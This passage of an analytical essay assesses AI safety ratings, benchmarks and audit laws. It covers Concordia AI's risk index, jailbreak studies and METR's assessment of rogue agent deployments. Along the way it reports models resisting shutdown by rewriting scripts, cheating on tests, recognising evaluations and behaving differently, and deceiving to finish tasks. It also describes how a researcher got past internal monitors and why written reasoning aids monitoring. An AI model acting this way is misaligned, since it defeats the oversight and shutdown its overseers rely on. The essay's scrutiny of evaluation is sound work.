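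The index's evidence for a company can concern several versions of its model, a limit the index does not list. The reviewers judged xAI's risk assessment from documents about Grok 4.1, while the benchmark scores belong to Grok 4.3. For Alibaba, the two models are Qwen 3.5 Max and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max. A company may have tested one version carefully and the next one hardly at all. The Summer 2026 edition was still the latest in early December, but several of the companies had already replaced the models it covers.

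### Tests that disagree with each other

The weak correlations may not be due to the framework grades alone, because the benchmarks do not agree very well with one another either. With Google DeepMind's averages recalculated, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks run from 0.57 to 0.82 and average 0.70. The framework grades correlate with the benchmarks at 0.59 on average. A rating of a company's documents therefore predicts its score on a benchmark only a little less well than another benchmark does, at least for these eight companies.

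Z.ai, for example, came first on AIR-Bench but sixth on HELM Safety by the published averages, mainly because it scored 0.46 on XSTest. Its model may refuse too readily, which wouldn't hurt its score on AIR-Bench but would lower it a lot on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts. That can't fully explain the results, though, because an overcautious model should have scored higher than 0.80 on HarmBench. Someone who saw only one of these two Stanford benchmarks would judge Z.ai very differently from someone who saw only the other.

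Newer tests show the same thing for Google. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. But on a test of whether models cheat to get a good score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two Google results are for different models, so a rating of Google based on tests would depend heavily on which model and which test the grader picked.

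## Concordia AI's risk index: grading by test results alone

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance in China, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, an index that scores models only on test results. Developers get no credit for having a safety board or a published framework. The index's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

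The platform covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score for each danger. In chemistry, for example, one test measures a model's knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, and another measures how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, where a higher number means more danger.

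### Capability multiplied by weak safeguards

A simple formula shows how an index of this kind behaves. It is an illustration, not Concordia's own formula. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and well guarded | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Weaker and almost unguarded | 40 | 10 | 36 |

The weaker model is rated four and a half times as risky, because almost nothing stops people from using the ability it has. The formula does not adjust risk for capability, which is appropriate for a measure of danger.

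The capable model's good result depends heavily on its safety score. If the true score were 85 instead of 90, its risk would rise by half, from 8 to 12. The same five-point error would raise the weaker model's risk only from 36 to 38. An index like this is therefore least precise for the models that look safest. If someone found a reliable way around the capable model's safeguards and its safety score dropped to 10, its risk would be 72, twice the weaker model's.

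Under multiplication, half the capability also counts as half the danger. Suppose a model can't help a novice work with a pathogen until it can correct every serious mistake in the procedure. A model with a capability score of 40 might then be close to harmless even without safeguards, and the ranking would reverse.

Concordia also compares models without a formula. It places a model on its "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Both models in the table qualify. A third model with a capability score of 35 and a safety score of 60 would not, because the weaker model in the table is both more capable and less safe.

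In the first report, most models on this frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. A developer can therefore make its products riskier by making them more capable, even if it doesn't weaken any safeguards, and a rating of its written policies would not reflect the change.

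### Results by company and by quarter

In the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose in all four areas: by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Because a record can't fall, these figures are a poor guide to the typical new model. They are more useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can pick the most dangerous model available.

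OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models, as did biological risk in the Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent. Models from three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax, had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk that later subsided.

Another index based on tests gave a similar result for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the centre's risk index and calls it the safest frontier model at the time. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute also put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second on practices, so ratings of practices and of test results agree fairly well about the leaders. They agree less well about DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose risk scores both fell in three of the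 four areas although neither company had published a safety framework by mid-2026.

The first report also shows how much a safety score can depend on the choice of questions. Concordia used two tests of whether models refuse harmful biology requests. On SciKnowEval, 40 per cent of the models refused more than 80 per cent of the requests. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15 per cent did that well, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent of the requests.

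In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced the first-quarter results under a headline about diverging trends. Safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety on loss of control was stagnating. A single average over the four areas would not have shown this difference.

In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so a change of method may explain some of the rise. Under the formula above, a capability score that went from 60 to 90 would raise risk by only half. A severalfold rise would require much weaker safeguards or a different scale. Scoring the same models with both versions would be the best check.

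### DeepSeek with and without guardrails

Concordia tested a single model more thoroughly for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia chose the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a client still has some reason to be lenient, though several of the findings are unflattering.

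The evaluators tested the model with and without additional guardrails. In one set of tests, where the model could avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to the model's answers, lowered its safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

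An index needs both sets of figures because anyone can download DeepSeek's leading models and run them without the guardrails. Attacks can also greatly change a risk score. In the simple formula, a model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 90 has a risk score of 6. A jailbreak that lowers its safety score by 50 points raises its risk score to 36.

The model was less capable of doing harm than the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas tested (the fifth was harmful manipulation). It was also substantially safer than the previous version. But Concordia AI warns that a model with less dangerous abilities is not necessarily less risky in use, and the results under attack support this warning.

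### Stolen weights, internal models and banned accounts

An index built from a model's answers covers only some of the ways a developer could cause harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, lists three kinds of risk that companies address in their safety frameworks: misuse through the customer interface, misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Tests through the customer interface cover misuse fairly well and misalignment in part, but they don't measure how well the developer protects the weights.

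If most of a model's safety score comes from filters that the developer runs around it, the score may no longer apply once the model is stolen, because the thief gets the capability without the filters. According to the blog post, if rivals could immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, a developer that slowed down for safety would also risk falling behind them. To judge the chance of theft, a grader has to examine security staff, access rules and computer systems, which are matters of structure and process.

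Outside raters usually can't test a model that a company uses only internally. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Staff were using the more capable one heavily for tasks such as writing software. The company also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". A rater with access only to released models could not have tested the model that was doing much of this work. Some outsiders have had better access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information on how the companies used them.

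An index based on models' answers would also give a company no credit for monitoring after release. Suppose that each attempt to get round a model's safeguards has a 2 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the company notices and closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A test that measures how often single attempts work would give 2 per cent in both cases. The real benefit of monitoring is smaller than this example suggests, because the attacker could open new accounts.

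### Safety scores that partly measure ability

Even within their proper scope, safety tests may measure something other than safety. Ren and colleagues made this objection well known in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", the practice of presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. For instance, a question meant to test truthfulness may mainly test factual knowledge. More capable models then get better safety scores even if nobody has worked on safety.

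In a risk index, this could hide a growing danger. For example, a model with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 60 has a risk of 20 under the simple formula. If its successor has a capability of 75, and greater knowledge alone lifts its safety score to 75, the risk falls to 18.75, even though the new model can do more harm and its safeguards are no better.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether agent-safety benchmarks can replace one another. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as email or a web browser. The researchers ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and 18 of the models had usable results on three of the benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material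 it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

| Model | R-Judge: share of harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: resistance to hidden instructions | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, but it had the second-worst resistance to hidden instructions and the worst record on harmless cases, calling 96 per cent of them unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may also overstate its safety, because the score is based on how much of a harmful task the agent finished, so failing earns the same credit as refusing. Lack of skill can't fully explain the result, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on a test of graduate-level science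 and still scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

Each benchmark measures a different behaviour, so these disagreements don't make any of them invalid. But a developer choosing a model by one "agent safety" score could pick a very different model using another.

R-Judge's usual score also has a plain flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In the test, 52.7 per cent of the records were unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would therefore have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

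F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. An easy fix is to use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records. The program would then score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

The evidence for the safetywashing objection was mixed. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which fits the objection. But the share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, models with higher MMLU scores tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Any improvement in safety scores on that test would have had to overcome the effect of capability.

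Wang and colleagues found the closest agreement between AgentHarm and a set of jailbreak attacks, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for knowledge. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The result supports Concordia's use of refusal tests for much of its evidence on misuse, but offers little support for its loss-of-control scores, which use honesty tests such as MASK.

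Their study also shows that small comparisons, such as the one between eight companies' framework grades and their benchmark scores, can be unreliable. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm and recognition of harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result isn't very stable either, since leaving out a single developer gives a correlation between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on which one.

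### The same questions in a different form

A safety score can also change when the questions stay the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. He registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that wraps a model and organises its work.

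In a smaller experiment with five models, he compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. Removing the answer options raised the safety score by 4.8 percentage points on bias and by 19.6 points on sycophancy. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge read the open-ended ones. A company could gain almost 20 points on sycophancy by choosing the open-ended version, without changing its model.

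Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and has a final copy combine the results. Splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering different questions from the ones the test's designers wrote.

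The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Anthropic's Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 better by 18.8. A ranking based only on tests of the bare models could therefore be wrong for a customer who uses this kind of scaffold. The tests did not cover weapons or loss of control, so the effects there could be larger or smaller. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with another model.

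He then estimated how reliably one combined score would tell the models apart, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The estimate was 0.25, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. The range is too wide to prove that a combined score is useless, but such a score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a review of 373 studies. They want graders to report capability, behaviour under attack and company disclosure separately, because a combined score can improve while one of these gets worse. They treat the weaknesses of tests as a case of Goodhart's law (when people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure). Developers who train against a benchmark can raise their score without producing the behaviour it is supposed to indicate.

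The review also cites two studies of how common these weaknesses are. One found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The other looked at 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Omitting them is a serious problem for a risk index, because a five-point error can change a well-guarded model's risk by half.

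### How much attacks weaken a model

Refusal tests that use only plain requests don't show how a model responds to a determined attacker. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each request to a model twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and the researchers include employees of Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google DeepMind. They tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and reported results for 11 types of attack.

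Their main measure is the *resilience gap*, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. On average, 11.08 per cent of answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

This average combines two very different groups. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the gaps add up to about 61 points for all eight models and about 63 for the three smaller ones, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

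The benchmark uses only known attacks, each in a single message, so its results don't establish that large models have solved the problem of jailbreaks. The adaptive attacks in Concordia's DeepSeek assessment lowered that model's score by at least 40 points or so. The two studies used different models and scales, but a drop this large suggests that a fixed set of attacks can badly understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, although one model required 40 times as much expert effort as another. That difference would appear in a measure of effort but not in a record of whether anyone succeeded.

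Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The models may really be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. They may also have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak, in which case they might refuse a harmless request in the same form. The AI judges are another possible cause, because they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

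Testing each request with and without an attack removes some of this judging error from the gap between the two rates. Suppose the judges catch every unsafe answer but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the safe ones. The true rates would then be about 6.4 per cent for plain requests and 14.4 per cent under attack. Both are well below the published figures, but the gap of 8.0 points is close to the published 7.57. This works only if the judges make the same mistakes in both conditions, and jailbreaks tend to produce odd answers that may be harder to judge.

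The resilience gap is also a bad measure of safety on its own. A model whose safe answers fall from 99 to 90 per cent under attack has a gap of 9 points. A model that falls from 70 to 68 per cent has a gap of only 2, but gives more than three times as many unsafe answers during attacks. Maple and colleagues therefore treat ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, and want readers to consider capability too, because a system that does nothing is never unsafe.

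### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit. OpenAI has noticed newer models doing this increasingly often, according to a report by The Decoder listed on the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

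Suppose a model complies with 30 per cent of harmful requests of a certain kind in ordinary use, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Its measured rate is 0.2 × 30, or 6 per cent. A competitor that complies with only 10 per cent of these requests but never recognises a test would score 10 per cent and look worse. If the next version of the first model recognised 95 per cent of tests, its measured rate would fall to 1.5 per cent. Its developer could report a fourfold improvement, even though the model would still comply with 30 per cent of these requests in ordinary use.

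Running more tests doesn't reduce this error, unlike the random noise in hospital death rates, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. The error may also affect companies unequally, because more capable models are probably better at noticing when they're being tested. A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills might also deliberately do worse on it. In the simple formula, a lower capability score and a higher safety score both make the model look less risky.

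Tests can also overstate the risk. A model that takes a shutdown scenario for fiction may resist because the story seems to call for it. In its DeepSeek assessment, Concordia AI checked the logs and often found signs that the model knew it was in a test, including in the tests of shutdown resistance. The figure of 40 per cent for rewritten shutdown scripts could therefore be too high or too low, and Concordia was right to advise caution about it. Logs show only the suspicions that a model writes down, so a log with no such signs doesn't rule out that the model suspected a test.

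The evaluators also noticed the model looking for shortcuts, such as searching for the answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Few of these attempts produced an exact shortcut. A shortcut that works can make a model look more skilled than it is. But a readiness to break into the test environment is worrying in itself, and a grader who threw out those runs would lose evidence about loss of control.

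The International AI Safety Report states that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. In Donabedian's terms, the last step, from tested behaviour to harm, still lacks validation.

### Running a test again

Tests still have an advantage over policy documents because other people can repeat them and find out that a result was wrong. Anyone can confirm the flaw in R-Judge by scoring a program that always answers "unsafe". Wang and colleagues added more models and discovered that their own apparent trade-off was spurious. Gringras has released his code so that others can look for the same kind of mistake in his work. A reader can dispute SaferAI's mark for a promise in a safety framework, but can't run an experiment to find out whether the company means to keep it.

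Graders can also put the same questions to every company. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that evaluators applied consistently across the leading models, and developers' own reports use different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. This makes Concordia's platform useful even if its scores are imperfect, since an error that affects all the models equally distorts their scores without changing their order. Comparing policies is harder, because each company chooses its own definitions and may leave out the difficult parts.

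Repeating a test can be difficult in practice. Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark only once per model, and note that researchers can't fully control which version of a model a company's service provides. Secrecy also makes repetition harder. MLCommons withholds its jailbreak prompts, partly to keep developers from training their models on them and attackers from using them, and only approved auditors and researchers can inspect the evidence. For its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, MLCommons divides more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can use the public set to see what kind of test to expect, but the private set determines the grade, and outsiders have to trust MLCommons about it.

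Repeating a test works well against bad luck and scoring mistakes, but it helps much less when a model recognises the test, because the model will probably recognise it the second time too.

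## Assessments with inside access: METR's Frontier Risk Report

An assessor who can see how a model behaves in ordinary work depends less on tests the model might recognise as tests. If that work happens inside an AI company, the assessor needs the company's permission, which METR got from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how they used those models. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR also had access to the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

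METR assessed a narrower danger than most graders do. It asked whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm within an AI company, and did not assess misuse by customers. It was particularly concerned with *rogue deployments*, sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

### Means, motive and opportunity

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information on how the companies use agents | Software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress is cheap to check; much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent |
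| Motive: would they try to do harm? | Incidents from public reports, from the companies and from METR's own tests; the incentives that training creates | Routine deception or overreach to finish hard tasks; no known egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Information on monitoring and model design; experiments on reasoning; a researcher's work inside Anthropic | Monitors caught many real cases, but their quality varied and a skilled attacker could get past them |

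From this, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The reassuring part of the conclusion depends partly on the agents' poor stealth and partly on their need to reason in writing. METR learned from information about the models' design that none of the companies' most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without a written chain of thought. It also measured the models' performance on four benchmarks without written reasoning. An agent with a complicated plan would therefore have to write much of it down, where a monitor could read it.

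METR also tested monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It inferred that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models, which have to plan in writing.

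That inference is reasonable as long as companies read the models' reasoning and it reflects what the models do. For the second condition, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could teach a model to write presentable reasoning that has little to do with what it does. The inference would also fail for a model that could plan at length without writing anything down, so a single design change could make METR's conclusion out of date.

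METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, whereas Concordia's loss-of-control scores use tests of that kind. METR relied more on incidents, and rated each one on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for what it did to avoid detection. Incidents from real work are better evidence of what agents do in practice, but companies can report only the incidents they notice, so a company with poor monitoring could report the fewest.

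### Four companies, no ranking

METR's summary of the report doesn't grade or rank the four companies. Its main conclusions are about the companies as a group, and METR wrote a separate private report for each one. Someone choosing between Google and OpenAI can learn from the summary that monitoring varied in quality, but not which of the two had better monitors.

A ranking would have been hard to defend anyway, because METR did not examine the companies equally closely. It describes weeks of hands-on work inside Anthropic and nothing similar at the other three. Grading companies by their number of known weaknesses would have penalised Anthropic for letting someone look for them, just as grading hospitals by the number of blood clots they find penalises those that do more scans.

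In an update for its supporters, who are not a neutral audience, METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR certainly had much better access than it once did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, asks readers not to treat METR's work on GPT-4 and early Claude models as audits. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected the findings to affect a release.

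METR also argues for assessing companies at regular intervals instead of assessing each model when it is released. This makes sense for loss-of-control risks, because companies use models internally before releasing them.

### From a stated practice to a working one

A company that says it monitors its AI agents has described a process, and outside graders can rarely learn much more than that. The Future of Life Institute's indicator for monitoring internal models, for example, depends mainly on the companies' own accounts. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, which shows that monitoring was taking place. It also attacked the monitors at Anthropic and learned something about how well they worked.

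The danger inside a company depends on the agents and the safeguards together, and METR could examine both. A rating of practices might have given the same credit to a monitor that catches nearly everything and one that catches very little, and a test of the model alone would not have covered the monitors.

Access can also expose misleading test results. METR found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some runs that had looked successful.

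### Consent, confidentiality and payment

METR could examine only companies that agreed to take part. The four that did are also the top four in the Future of Life Institute's index, so inside access has so far produced the most evidence about the companies outsiders already rated highest. It has produced none about DeepSeek or Mistral, which outsiders know less about.

METR also had to negotiate the agreements, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on their terms and the project's structure. A company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next, which gives METR a reason to keep good relations with all four.

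Confidentiality also affects what readers see, because the companies, after receiving their private reports, could approve which non-public evidence METR would share. Suppose those reports contained ten pieces of evidence, five reassuring and five worrying. If the companies held back two of the worrying ones, the public would see five reassuring pieces and three worrying ones, and could not tell that anything was missing. METR could still base its conclusion on all ten, but readers would have to take more of it on trust.

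METR does not accept payment for this work, so it has less of a financial conflict of interest than most auditors. Companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for use, and it still depends on their cooperation. Its relationship with Anthropic is especially close. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of all or part of three Anthropic risk reports, as well as an account of its attack on the company's monitors. Working this closely with a company makes an assessor better at finding faults, but may also make it more reluctant to describe them harshly.

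### Compliance and effectiveness

Two auditors with equally good access can still answer different questions. One may check whether a company followed its procedure (a *compliance audit*), while the other checks whether the procedure lowered the risk (an *effectiveness audit*).

Suppose a company's framework requires staff to attack a model's filters 500 times before release and fix what they find. A compliance auditor would check for 500 logged attempts on the right version of the model and a record of each fix. An effectiveness auditor would send the model dangerous requests with and without the filters. If the model answered 30 out of 100 without them and 27 with them, the filters would be stopping only a tenth of the dangerous answers, but the company could still pass its compliance audit.

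Concordia made this kind of comparison when it tested DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails. The yearly reviews that Anthropic promised in its 2025 framework, by contrast, were only for compliance.

An auditor who examines both a company's procedures and its models may not have tested whether the procedures work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine interviews about how a system was built with an examination of its data, models and results. They tried this method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They treat process and outcomes as complementary but incomplete signals of quality, and do not try to establish that one causes the other, which they say would require long studies across many fields.

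For some safeguards, such as filters and monitors, an auditor can avoid the long study by switching the safeguard off and measuring the difference. Nobody can briefly suspend a safety board to count the bad releases it prevents, so a compliance audit may be the best available option for boards and whistleblower channels.

The new laws and promises on outside audits mostly concern compliance:

| Arrangement | Who must take part | What the outsider checks |
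|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers, from 2028 | Mainly compliance |
| California SB 813 | No developer | Risk or compliance, though the audits it defines are for compliance |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, from 2029 | The law sets rules for auditors themselves |
| Pledges to embed evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Either, depending on the evaluators' access |
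| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Probably compliance, since it covers internal controls |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies, voluntarily | Overall risk and the effectiveness of monitoring |

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act resembles the California and New York laws on frontier AI but is the only one to require an independent audit. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year.

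Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff enough power. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so the audit should provide evidence about whether companies keep their written commitments, which is evidence that SaferAI's ratings lacked.

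It would not establish that a model is safe. The audit clause does not require companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before release, although PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* said the law does. Cooley (2026), another law firm, more accurately says the change requires companies to demonstrate that their processes are "actually operating as intended". But a process can operate as intended without reducing the risk much.

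Two provisions could bring the audit closer to assessing whether safeguards work. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to make that assessment, and the auditor can check that those assessments took place. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. The audit covers the section containing this ban, so an auditor may have to examine whether a company's claims about its safeguards are true. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith limits the scope of that examination.

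A company could also write a numerical limit on successful attacks into its framework. The auditor would then have to look at the results to confirm compliance, so the compliance audit would partly be an effectiveness audit. Companies have little reason to volunteer for this, and hardly any have set such limits.

The act handles some of the problems created by access better than METR's voluntary arrangement does. Auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted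 copy, and even the state has a right only to a redacted version.

Illinois also addresses the danger that METR studied. Developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries cover the companies' own work, and the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

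### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By 2028, the state must decide how they qualify. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fees do not depend on the results.

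Such organisations would be well suited to effectiveness audits, but no developer has to hire one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version also provided for "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum, but the final text does not. The law requires the organisations to report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but not on what they find at any company.

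Lawmakers also dropped a legal benefit of certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The change was probably sensible, since the presumption would have given companies a strong incentive to find the most lenient certifier.

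AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and people can report misconduct by registered auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that lawmakers weakened a conflict-of-interest rule before passing the bill. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit, but an earlier version would also have barred the auditor from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. The auditor must give its report to the company. Rules like these can make findings more trustworthy, but they don't require auditors to test whether safeguards work.

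Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, states will have to decide whether to copy the Illinois definition or also require tests of effectiveness.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. METR's weeks inside Anthropic are a useful model for this. An evaluator who can attack working safeguards and read agents' reasoning can provide some evidence of how well the safeguards work, while one who only reads documents and attends meetings can at most check compliance. Either kind of evaluator is of limited use to the public if the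 company decides what they may publish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit of internal controls would mostly show whether a company follows its own rules. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would risk embarrassment but face no penalty under the accord.

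## The 2026 agent incidents: what the grades had indicated

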